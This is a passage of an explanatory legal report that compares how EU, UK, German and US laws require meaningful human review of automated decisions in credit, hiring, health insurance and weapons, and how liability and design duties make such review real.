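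Under Article 22D, the Secretary of State may make regulations declaring that a described type of case does or does not have "meaningful human involvement", if both Houses of Parliament approve. Ministers could use this power to declare that a token click does not count, or that a brief check is enough. The ICO opened a consultation on new guidance on 31 March 2026, so organisations have had to apply the phrase before the regulator had finished explaining it.

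The same Act sets different rules for the police and the intelligence services:

- For law enforcement, the rules cover only decisions with *adverse* effects. The authority may withhold the information and the other safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation. If it does, it must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The suspect may never know about the decision, but a person still has to look at it.
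- For the intelligence services, a decision counts as "entirely" automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer who could have stepped in and did nothing is enough to take the decision outside the rule.

A human on the loop satisfies the intelligence test, even if that person never acts. The test is the weakest trigger among the laws compared here.

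### The EU's proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed its own revision in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital law. The proposal would have replaced the "right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision with a statement that such a decision is permitted "only where" one of the existing exceptions applies. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

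That objection is partly about emphasis. A rule that forbids something unless A, B or C holds permits the same conduct as a rule that allows it only if A, B or C holds. After SCHUFA, organisations already had to comply without waiting for a complaint. But the older wording has some value, because judges tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly and might be less strict about conditions on a permission.

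The more important change was to the contract exception. The Commission would have let a controller treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". Suppose a lender could have employees assess its loans, at greater cost. That alternative counts against full automation on a strict reading of "necessary", but it wouldn't under the Commission's wording. The lender would need to show only that it must decide on credit before it lends, which is true of every lender.

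Governments resisted the restructuring. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that an early compromise in the Council, where the member states negotiate, appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. In April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from the presidency, confirmed that the text kept the prohibition and the "rights-based nature" of the current article.

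The looser idea of necessity remained, however. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating mandate dated 22 June, restored the "right not to be subject to" wording, but its recital 38 states that a controller may fully automate a decision even if a human could also make it. Recitals guide how courts read a law, so this one would widen the exception that lenders, insurers and online shops are most likely to use, while leaving the main prohibition in place.

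None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia had voted against it, and that the European Parliament was expected to settle its own position in February. The two institutions will start negotiating only after that. Until they finish, the current Article 22, which the CJEU interpreted in SCHUFA, remains in force.

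### German administrative law: no discretion for machines

Germany has a separate rule for decisions by public authorities. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, or VwVfG), in force since 2017, lets an authority issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor a margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*).

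An official has discretion when the law lets the official choose the outcome, typically by using the word "may". An official has a margin of assessment when courts will not fully re-examine how the official applies a standard, such as when an examiner marks an essay. Registering a car involves neither if the owner meets every listed requirement, and German law permits fully automatic registration online. Waiving a building rule because it would cause a family unusual hardship involves discretion, so an official has to decide.

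Section 35a therefore depends on the kind of reasoning a decision needs, whereas Article 22 depends on how badly the decision affects somebody. Under Section 35a, even a minor discretionary decision is kept for an official, while a machine can make a serious one if the legislature permits it and the law dictates the answer. The case for this rule is quite strong, because a program that applies fixed conditions gives the result the legislature chose. If a program chooses among lawful outcomes, whoever configured it has made a choice for thousands of cases without seeing any of them.

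A related provision, section 24, requires an authority that uses automatic systems to consider relevant information the person provides that the automatic procedure would miss. Someone who receives an unlawful automated act can challenge it like any other administrative act, and a court can annul it.

Section 35a does not govern tax and social security authorities, which work under separate rules that allow more automation in routine cases. Because it is an ordinary statute, the legislature can also depart from it by passing a more specific one. It is still useful because it requires an authority to find a law that permits full automation before it starts.

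### Medical-necessity denials in American states

Health insurers in the United States often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, an AI tool may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds based "in whole or in part" on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary.

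The law also requires the clinician to review and consider the recommendation of the provider who asked for the treatment, the patient's medical history and the patient's individual circumstances. The tool may not base its output solely on data about groups of patients. The state regulator enforces these rules against insurers, and a patient can use California's existing grievance procedure and ask for an independent medical review.

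SB 1120 bars the software from denying, delaying or modifying care, but not from approving it. This requires human judgment where a mistake could keep patients from care they need, and lets insurers keep much of the speed of automation. The law does nothing to stop software from approving a useless or harmful procedure, though the patient's own doctor has at least proposed it.

Other states passed laws on the same subject in 2025, several of which took effect in 2026. Their wording differs more than their purpose:

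- Texas's SB 815 bars an automated system from making an adverse determination "wholly or partly".
- Maryland's HB 820 says that an AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care, and may not replace the role of a health care provider.
- Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually and to use independent medical judgement, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source.
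- Nebraska's LB 77, in force since January 2026, provides that an algorithm may not be the "sole basis" for denying, delaying or modifying care.

Nebraska's wording is close to the old French rule for banks and leaves the same loophole. Texas's is stricter, but a court may have to decide whether software has "partly" made the determination if it summarises a 200-page medical file and the physician reads only the summary before refusing. Reading "partly" broadly would stop insurers from using AI for much of the preparation, while reading it narrowly would let the summary shape the physician's decision.

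All these laws have the same gap, because federal law largely keeps states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves. Most American workers with insurance through their job belong to such plans. Whether SB 1120 protects a patient in California can therefore depend on the patient's employer.

### The use of force and nuclear weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, is the American military's main rule on autonomous weapons. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. It allows autonomous weapon systems, which it defines as systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

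The 2023 directive reserves for senior officials the decision to build and field autonomous weapons. They must review a weapon before formal development begins and again before forces use it. They check, among other things, that the system will work as intended in realistic conditions and that operators can understand and control it. These reviews authorise the weapon rather than each shot, which may be the only kind of human authority that can work for a defence system that must intercept a missile within seconds.

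The directive's exemptions from senior review are broad. They cover human-supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden or massed attack, and "semi-autonomous" weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Because the directive is department policy, not a statute, the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, although the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires it to notify the congressional defence committees when it does. The directive gives no remedy to civilians injured by a weapon, and a commander who breaks it answers to superiors.

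Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 makes it United States policy that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Under that principle, a person has to do something for a launch to happen, so silence or a missed deadline cannot count as consent. Britain's test for its intelligence services is nearly the reverse, because an opportunity to intervene satisfies it even if nobody uses it.

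But section 1638 is a statement of policy, with no penalty or enforcement procedure. It also does not solve the problem the CJEU faced in SCHUFA. A president might personally order a launch because software reported incoming missiles, just as a bank employee personally refused a loan because of a score. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. That promise covers the warning as well as the order, but it is a policy that a later administration can drop.

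International law has no equivalent rule specifically for autonomous weapons. A group of government experts has discussed them since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The group's draft text referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and its mandate called for a report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so any one state can block an agreement. The UN General Assembly does not need consensus, and in December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further consultations. However, its resolutions do not bind states, and a treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

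### How one added person defeats "solely"

A lender that receives 10,000 applications a month and lets software decide all of them needs an exception under the EU's rule. It could instead hire an employee to press "Confirm" on each result. At ten seconds an application, this would take about 28 hours a month and cost less than a week's wages. A proper review of 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours, the work of about 16 full-time employees. On a literal reading of "solely", either arrangement would remove the need for an exception.

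Regulators' explanations have encouraged the literal reading. The ICO's old guidance used the phrase "no human involvement". *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes processing as automated where an organisation carries it out "without human intervention". European regulators have warned that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, but someone then has to prove that the gesture was token.

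A nominal human reviewer can leave the individual worse off than an openly automated decision would. A lender that admits to full automation under the contract exception must give the applicant a human review on request. If the lender adds a nominal reviewer instead, it can argue that Article 22 never applied and that no such review is required, which gives companies an incentive to involve a person just for show.

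Rules that avoid the word "solely" can have the same weakness. Section 35a restricts administrative acts that a machine issues "fully", so it does not apply if an official releases each one, even when the decision involves discretion. Under Directive 3000.09, an operator who taps through a list of targets that software proposed has arguably "selected" them. The weapon would then count as semi-autonomous and would not need the senior review. Medical laws have the same problem because a licensed physician can sign denials in bulk, as journalists reported of one American insurer in 2023.

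Legislators and courts have tried several ways to prevent token human review. In SCHUFA, the court considered whether the score nearly always settles the outcome, even when a person makes the final decision. Britain's test is whether human involvement is "meaningful". California's new employment act, SB 947, adds a duty for employers who rely "primarily" on software. SB 1120 lists what the physician must consider. This list seems the most useful of these measures, because an investigator can check which documents the reviewer opened instead of trying to establish the reviewer's state of mind. However, a record of opened documents doesn't show that the physician thought about them.

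Dropping "solely", as France did for its courts in 1978, would close the loophole, but it would also ban any automated contribution to a decision. Almost every modern decision uses some software, so the ban would cover a physician who looks up a drug interaction or a loan officer who uses a spreadsheet. This is a good reason to limit such wording to a short list of decisions, such as a court's judgment of a defendant or an insurer's refusal of treatment.

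### The laws compared

| Law | Decision covered | Trigger words | Main exceptions | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 (EU) | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on an individual | "based solely on automated processing"; after SCHUFA, includes a score on which a third party "draws strongly" | Contract, authorising law, explicit consent | Human intervention on request where the contract or consent exception applies; complaint, compensation, fines |
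| Articles 22A to 22D (UK) | The same, but prohibited only for sensitive data or where the legal ground is a recognised legitimate interest | "no meaningful human involvement" | For sensitive data: explicit consent, or a contract or law plus substantial public interest | Information, representations, human intervention and contest, all available after the decision |
| Section 35a VwVfG (Germany) | Administrative acts that involve discretion or a margin of assessment, or that no law allows a machine to issue | "fully" by automatic means | A more specific statute; separate rules for tax and social security | Challenge to the act, which a court can annul |
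| SB 1120 (California) | Denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity | "in whole or in part" | Approvals by software; employers' self-funded plans | Grievance, independent medical review, action by the state regulator |
| Directive 3000.09 (US), 2023 version | Developing and fielding autonomous weapons | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Semi-autonomous weapons, supervised defence of bases and ships, urgent waiver | Internal discipline only |
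| Section 1638 (US) | Carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons | "positive human actions" | None listed | None; it is a statement of policy |

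## What counts as a human decision, who must prove it and who is liable

The laws that reserve decisions for people mostly don't specify how much a person must do for an approval to count as a decision. If the finance manager reads an €80,000 invoice, phones the supplier and approves the payment, she has plainly decided. But her employer would also have a record with her name on it if she had approved the invoice along with forty others between two meetings. Courts and legislators have begun to write tests to distinguish these cases, and some now require the organisation to prove which one happened.

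### Uber's review team in Krakow

Uber cut several drivers off from its app after its software signalled possible fraud. The drivers used the GDPR to ask how the company had reached these decisions. What Uber had to tell them depended on whether the decisions were automated in the sense of Article 22. Uber said they were not, because employees on its Risk team in Krakow had investigated every case by hand.

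On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this account. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber hadn't shown that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures for drivers whose cases turned out differently after a warning and a temporary block. Uber could easily have produced such figures if the team had regularly cleared drivers.

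*Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that Uber had wrongly refused information to three of the four drivers, and that the fourth hadn't sufficiently proved a wrongful refusal. The firm concludes from the case that a reviewer must be authorised and competent to change the decision. According to Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, the court also held that trade secrets didn't justify withholding information relevant to explaining the decisions.

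The court ruled against Ola, another ride-hailing company, on the same day. WageIndicator lists the drivers' requests, which included Ola's "fraud probability score", its "earning profile" of each driver and how it allocated journeys. Across the Uber and Ola cases, the court treated assigning rides and calculating fraud scores as automated decisions, eight months before the CJEU took a similar view of credit scores in SCHUFA.

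Uber lost the argument about the Krakow team because it held all the evidence about the team and offered very little of it. This is a sensible way to treat a company that relies on human review as its defence. But the drivers had to go to an appeal court to get this result, and they won only a right to information.

### Five elements of a real review

The Amsterdam court weighed Uber's evidence as a whole. American drafters have preferred to list what a reviewer must know, have or do. Together, their lists contain five elements: information, competence, time, power to change the result, and independence from the software's output.

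California's privacy regulations on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027. They apply when technology replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. The regulations, as quoted by Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, define substantial replacement as a business using the output "to make a decision without human involvement". *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) gives the three conditions for human involvement: the reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, examine it along with anything else relevant to the case, and have the power to make or change the decision based on that examination.

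If a business meets all three conditions, the regulations don't apply to its tool, as the employment law firm Littler points out. Otherwise, the business must generally let people either opt out or appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result, among other duties. So a company can often choose between paying for proper review at the start and accepting these duties.

Colorado has two tests, which apply at different times. *Senate Bill 26-189* gives people a right to "meaningful human review" after a decision goes against them, and defines that phrase. Separate rules from the state's attorney general set out what an employer or lender must show about the person who made the original decision. The table below also includes the duty to "corroborate" in California's SB 947.

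| Element | California privacy regulations | SB 947 | Colorado: the original decision | Colorado: review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The output and any other relevant information | Data behind the output, or other supporting information | "Substantial information" besides the output | Relevant, available primary evidence, and enough about the output to understand it |
| Competence | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Not specified | Expertise in the subject | Training in conducting the review |
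| Time | Not specified | Not specified | "The time reasonably necessary" | No minimum, but a 45-day deadline |
| Power | Authority to make or change the decision | A finding against the output bars its use | Authority to conduct one's own review | Authority to approve, modify or override |
| Independence | The decision rests on the reviewer's own analysis | Not specified | An independent review or analysis | Must not "default to the system output"; AI may not assist |

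Competence means different things in these columns. California's privacy regulations emphasise knowledge of the tool, while Colorado's test for the original decision emphasises knowledge of the subject. When a company hires a bookkeeper, a data analyst may know how often the hiring score is wrong but not what a good bookkeeper does, and a finance manager may know the job but not the score's error rate. Subject expertise seems the better requirement if the reviewer can check the case directly, since she can then catch an error without knowing how the software made it. If she can't, knowing the tool matters more, because knowing how it usually fails may be her only way to spot an error.

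Time gets the least attention, and only one column includes a requirement for enough of it. Yet even a reviewer with authority, training and a complete file can't do much in fifteen seconds. Time is also the easiest element to measure, because most software already records when someone opens a document and when they press Approve.

Independence is the hardest to establish. Colorado's statutory phrase, that the reviewer "does not default to the system output", describes a habit, which a single file rarely reveals. If a reviewer agrees with the software about one applicant, she may have checked carefully or not at all. An investigator would have to examine many of her decisions using statistical tests.

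### What SB 947 requires

Governor Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the final text. The act covers decisions to discipline or dismiss an employee, and an employer's duties depend on how much weight it gives the software.

Consider a warehouse whose software scores workers' speed and recommends dismissing one of them.

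- If the employer dismisses the worker on the recommendation alone, it has relied "solely" on the system, which the act forbids.
- If the recommendation is the main reason, the employer has relied "primarily" on it. It must then direct a person to corroborate the decision, and must give the worker a written notice.
- If the recommendation is a minor item in a file that already has two written warnings and a witness statement, neither duty applies.

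The act doesn't define "primarily", so employers have a reason to describe every score as one factor among several. But once someone shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it complied with the act.

That clause is triggered by a "disciplinary or deactivation" decision and omits the word "termination", so an employer who dismissed someone for a reason other than misconduct might argue that the burden of proof never shifted. A court would probably reject that argument, because the end of the same sentence refers to "the disciplinary or termination decision".

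The person may corroborate the output with supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or witness interviews. The person may also use "data that was collected or used to produce" the output, which weakens the duty considerably. Suppose the worker's handheld scanner was faulty and missed half the parcels. A reviewer who checks the score against the scanner's log will find that they match. She would discover the fault only if she spoke to the worker or the supervisor, and the act doesn't require her to speak to anyone.

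If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to make the decision. This gives the reviewer real but limited power, because the employer may still dismiss the worker for other reasons. The act also sets no standard for the reviewer's training, seniority or time.

The notice must reach the worker with the decision. It must state that the employer relied primarily on the automated decision system (ADS) and that "a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the ADS output". It must also name a contact, and the worker can ask for a meaningful description of the personal data the system used. An employer who skipped the review would therefore have to make a false statement in writing, which is riskier than saying nothing.

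### How SB 947 differs from the bill vetoed in 2025

Newsom had vetoed an earlier version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), which would have required employers to tell workers before using such systems. Fisher Phillips (2026), an employment law firm, reports that his veto message criticised this duty as overly burdensome. SB 947 left the duty out from the start and requires notice only after a decision.

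Legislators narrowed SB 947 as it moved through the two chambers. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, the April version would have required a human reviewer to carry out an "independent investigation" even when an employer used an output merely "to assist" in a decision. The final act requires corroboration instead, and only when the employer relies primarily on the output. The bill as introduced also banned tools that try to predict employees' future behaviour. Legislators narrowed this to a ban on predicting that workers will exercise their legal rights and punishing them for it.

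CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), which tracks the bill's successive versions, shows other cuts. Workers lost the right to sue for damages under the act, and they will receive a description of the last twelve months of their data instead of a copy.

The California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis from June, described a bill that still covered "deactivation", the removal of a worker from an app. The final act drops that word from its main duties and refers to "employees" where earlier versions referred to "workers". A California driver who lost access to an app as Uber's drivers did in the Amsterdam cases would have no protection under SB 947 unless the driver counted as an employee.

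The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the act, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. Unions and employers can waive the act through a collective agreement that does so explicitly and protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026. It replaced a broader AI act and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new act applies when software "materially influences" a decision about someone's education, job, home, loan, insurance, health care or public benefits. To meet that definition, the output must both be more than a trivial factor in the decision and affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people.

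An applicant has almost no way to prove either part. She knows that she applied and that the company turned her down, but the evidence of what happened in between is in the company's records or a manager's memory. The attorney general's rules therefore start from a presumption against the company.

*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes Rule 6.2 as adopted in November. Under the rule, the state presumes that an output materially influenced a decision if it produced "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a person and the deployer reviewed it before or during the decision.

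The company can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided:

- That person carried out an independent review or analysis of substantial information other than the output.
- That person had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- That person had the authority to conduct such a review.
- That person had expertise in the subject.
- The company made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

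An August draft from the Colorado Department of Law was easier on companies in one respect. According to Fisher Phillips, the presumption would have applied only if the output was also consistent with the final outcome. In the adopted version, a mismatch appears instead to be something the company can raise in its defence. The draft also offered two alternative standards for rebutting the presumption, one of which companies would have found easier to meet, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026).

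Business groups thought the presumption went too far. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the state should narrow it to match the statute. The objection has some merit, because the statute requires that an output affect the outcome, and a manager can look at a score and disregard it. However, the presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence, and the company is the one party that has any.

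If a company loses the argument over the tool's influence, the act covers the tool, and the company owes the applicant an explanation and a chance for human review. The loss doesn't make the decision unlawful either, and whether anyone discriminated is a separate question.

The rules may also take a while to have any effect. Staney described them on 3 December as adopted but not yet final. A court order in a case brought by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge's ruling.

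### One hiring file

Suppose the manufacturer from the invoice example advertises for an accounts clerk in Denver, and 180 people apply. Software scores each applicant out of 100 and ranks them. The finance manager looks at the ranked list, interviews the top twelve and hires the person in fourth place. Priya Nair, ranked ninth with a score of 71, was interviewed and turned down. Luis Ortega, ranked 41st with a score of 58, was not interviewed.

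The finance manager saw both scores, so the presumption applies to both rejections. The file contains the following evidence.

| What the company can show | Priya Nair | Luis Ortega |
|---|---|---|
| Independent review of substantial information | Her application, a marked spreadsheet test and two pages of interview notes | Nothing; nobody opened his application |
| Time reasonably necessary | A 45-minute interview and 20 minutes marking the test | None spent |
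| Authority | The finance manager chooses whom to hire | The same |
| Expertise | She has run the accounts team for eleven years | The same |
| A decision inconsistent with the output | She passed over the top three | He ranked low and was turned down, as the software suggested |

The company can probably rebut the presumption for Nair. Her case closely resembles an example Staney quotes from the rules, in which a manager reviews work samples, interviews each candidate and also sees an AI score. The presumption still applies in that example, but the manager can likely overcome it "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review".

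It can't do so for Ortega. The manager had the authority and expertise to review his application but didn't use them. Her careful work on the twelve interviews doesn't help, because it provides no information about him.

The company must therefore send Ortega a disclosure within 30 days explaining what part the software played. If he asks for more information, it has 15 days to reply. If he asks for a human review, it must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, without AI assistance. But the statute grants that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Someone else may have the job by then, and the company could argue that reopening the decision isn't reasonable.

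The other 167 people whom the manager didn't interview are in the same position as Ortega. Reading all 168 applications for five minutes each before choosing whom to interview would have taken 14 hours. If reviews of rejections take 15 minutes each, they would also take 14 hours in total if 56 of the 168 people, a third, asked for one. Fewer may well ask, so the rule doesn't force the company to read applications first. Five minutes per application might not be enough to rebut the presumption anyway.

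Now suppose the manager interviewed Nair just as thoroughly but threw away her notes. The company's case would be much weaker, though the quality of the decision would be the same. A manager who skimmed the interview while software wrote two pages of notes could leave a better file than one who listened. The rule does put companies with no evidence at a disadvantage, which may be the most a rule about paperwork can do.

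California's privacy regulations could give a different result for Nair because they require the reviewer to know how to interpret the output. The finance manager's eleven years in accounts wouldn't be enough if she didn't know what a score of 71 meant. The result for Ortega would be similar, since nobody reviewed his application. Littler warns that real human involvement may be impractical when software ranks thousands of applicants for a few jobs.

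### The moral crumple zone

Proof that a person made a decision also identifies someone to blame. In her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how that blame can be misplaced. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame when a system they only partly controlled fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

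One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost coolant. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators acted on what they could see and received much of the early blame.

Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable readings. They made serious errors, but years of flying with automation had given them little practice at flying by hand in such difficult conditions.

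A later case is harder to judge. In March 2018 one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors brought no criminal case against Uber. Federal investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the well-known tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. Both the driver and the company could have prevented the death, but the company could have done so much earlier and more easily.

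A legal duty to name an approver can create more positions like these. Suppose an insurer gives a physician 300 refusals to sign in a day, and one of them harms a patient. The file contains the physician's signature but no record of the manager who set the quota.

The five elements of a real review offer a reasonable way to divide the blame. If the physician had the records, the training, an hour for the case and the power to approve the treatment, but didn't read the file, she is at fault. If the insurer gave her only ninety seconds, it should answer for the result, because it made a real review impossible and it would be unfair to hold her to that standard. She shares some of the blame if she signed anyway, but punishing only her would leave the quota in place for the next physician.

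The new American laws mostly do not punish the reviewer. SB 947 fines the employer. In Colorado, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, developers and deployers may each be liable for unlawful discrimination in proportion to their fault. Colorado's act also voids contract terms that would shield either from liability for its own violations. Without that provision, a large software company could require small customers, by contract, to pay for discrimination caused by its software.

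Neither approach stops an employer from disciplining a reviewer who refuses to endorse the software's output. SB 947 forbids retaliation against an employee for any action taken to "assist in any manner" in its enforcement. A reviewer fired for declining to corroborate a score could try to rely on that wording, though it seems to have been written to protect the worker dismissed over the score.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

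A company might also try to blame the software, as Air Canada did with its chatbot. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The act does not make anybody liable for harm merely because an AI system was involved. The person suing must still prove whatever the ordinary law requires, such as carelessness. The defendant can still argue that something else caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another person was partly at fault.

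That last argument leaves room for a moral crumple zone. Suppose the invoice agent pays a fraudster, and the manufacturer sues the provider. The provider can't argue that the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that its manual told customers to have a person check every change of bank details, and that the finance manager approved this one in four seconds. The human check then serves as a defence for the company that built the agent. Whether that defence is fair depends on what the provider showed her. If its approval screen never showed that the bank details had changed, the manual's instruction was close to useless.

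An outsider who suffers harm is in a better position. An employer is generally liable for what employees do wrong in the course of their work, so the manufacturer gains little by blaming its own manager when an outsider sues. In those cases, AB 316 and this ordinary rule together leave the organisation few ways to avoid liability.

### The duty to inquire in English law

Long before AI, English public law addressed what a decision-maker must know. In 1976 the voters of Tameside, near Manchester, elected a new council that wanted to keep the area's grammar schools, which its predecessor had planned to abolish. The education secretary, who could overrule a council that was acting unreasonably, ordered it to carry out the old plan. The council resisted, and the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled in its favour.

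Lord Diplock's test was whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to obtain the information he needed to answer it correctly. Lawyers call this the Tameside duty. A public official who has full authority and follows every procedure can still act unlawfully by failing to find out enough.

The duty suits automated recommendations well. A council officer might stop a housing benefit because software has flagged the claim as likely fraud, when payslips in the claimant's file would settle the matter. If the officer reads only the flag, a lawyer can argue that no reasonable officer would have looked no further. The argument doesn't depend on whether the decision was "solely" automated, so adding a person to press Confirm doesn't defeat it.

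In a 2005 case about the sale of health supplements, the Court of Appeal held that a minister can't be treated as knowing everything that the department's civil servants know. Officials must pass on enough for the minister to make an informed decision. By analogy, an officer shouldn't be able to claim to have considered a 200-page file just because software processed it. The officer would need a summary that included the important points, and the law would have to allow for summaries, since ministers have always depended on them.

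Public bodies may also have to investigate the software. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty when it used live facial recognition, because it had never properly checked whether the program was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential, which the court found commercially understandable, but the court held that this didn't release the police from their duty. The Amsterdam court was similarly firm about Uber's trade secrets.

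The Tameside duty is limited. Courts let the public body decide how much inquiry to make, and intervene only if no reasonable body could have been satisfied with so little. A judge can't quash a decision just because they would have preferred another phone call. The duty applies to public bodies, so it doesn't cover the manufacturer's hiring or an ordinary lender's refusals. Someone who wins usually gets a fresh decision instead of money, and the officer may look at the payslips this time and still reach the same result.

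### Whether liability makes review real

A company can respond to liability by reviewing decisions properly or by collecting signatures that make it look as if it did. Which is cheaper depends on the penalty and the chance of getting caught.

SB 947 sets a penalty of $500. If a proper corroboration takes three hours at $60 an hour, it costs $180, while a five-minute nominal review costs $5. The nominal review saves $175, so it is cheaper on average whenever the probability that the state discovers and penalises it is below 35% ($175/$500). Labour inspectors are unlikely to examine close to a third of an employer's dismissals.

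This calculation leaves out much of the employer's possible liability. One dismissal may involve several violations, for example if the notice was also false. A court can award attorney's fees and punitive damages in some actions under the act. The dismissed worker may also have a separate discrimination claim, in which a file showing that nobody checked the score would look bad for the employer. Still, the penalty alone is less than the cost of the work the act requires.

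Colorado's act gives companies another reason to wait. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and Staney notes that companies have 60 days to fix a violation. A company that expects this chance can start real reviews after the first warning letter. The act's presumption is a better incentive, because a company that can prove real review escapes the act's duties for that decision. This benefit doesn't depend on anyone catching violations, but a company that never expects an inquiry may assume that it qualifies.

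Holding reviewers personally liable for bad results could strengthen their existing incentive to agree with the software, unless the law also penalised them for agreeing without looking. Suppose the finance manager hires someone whom the software ranked fortieth, and the new clerk performs badly. Her superiors will ask why she ignored the score. If she hires the top-ranked applicant and that goes badly, she can point to the software. Agreeing is therefore safer for her even when she thinks the software is wrong.

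Liability probably does the most good when it falls on the organisation that sets the workload, and when that organisation must prove what its reviewers did. SB 947 and Colorado's rules both partly do this, and the Amsterdam court reached a similar result through ordinary litigation. When liability falls mainly on the person who signs, the organisation has protected itself for the cost of a salary and has no reason to give that person more than ninety seconds to review a decision.

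## Duties to build and staff systems so that people can oversee them

A design duty regulates the product and the workplace rather than individual decisions, so a regulator can find a breach before a bad decision has harmed anyone. For example, when a physician reviews cases for an insurer, the duty applies to the daily quota the insurer set and the screen a software company designed before she reviewed any case. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 contains such a duty, but the fullest example is in the EU's AI Act, where Article 14 governs how the provider builds a system and Article 26 governs how the deployer staffs it.

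Both articles cover only "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and Annex I lists product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts, whose products may contain high-risk AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software, credit scoring, exam scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples. Paying company invoices is not a listed use, so neither article would cover the manufacturer's invoice agent, however large its payments. Both would cover the manufacturer's hiring software if the company used it at a plant in Lille.

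An employer can't escape these duties by adding a human reviewer. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines provide that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change what the system is for. This avoids the weakness of the GDPR's Article 22, which can stop applying to a decision when one person is added to the process.

### What the provider must build

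The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires a design that lets people "effectively" oversee the system while it is in use, with suitable "human-machine interface tools". This is a duty to make oversight possible, so a provider could meet it with a product that nobody actually oversees.

Under paragraph 2, the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as the intended use. Accepting every score without opening an application is arguably a foreseeable misuse of hiring software, so the provider should plan for recruiters who do this.

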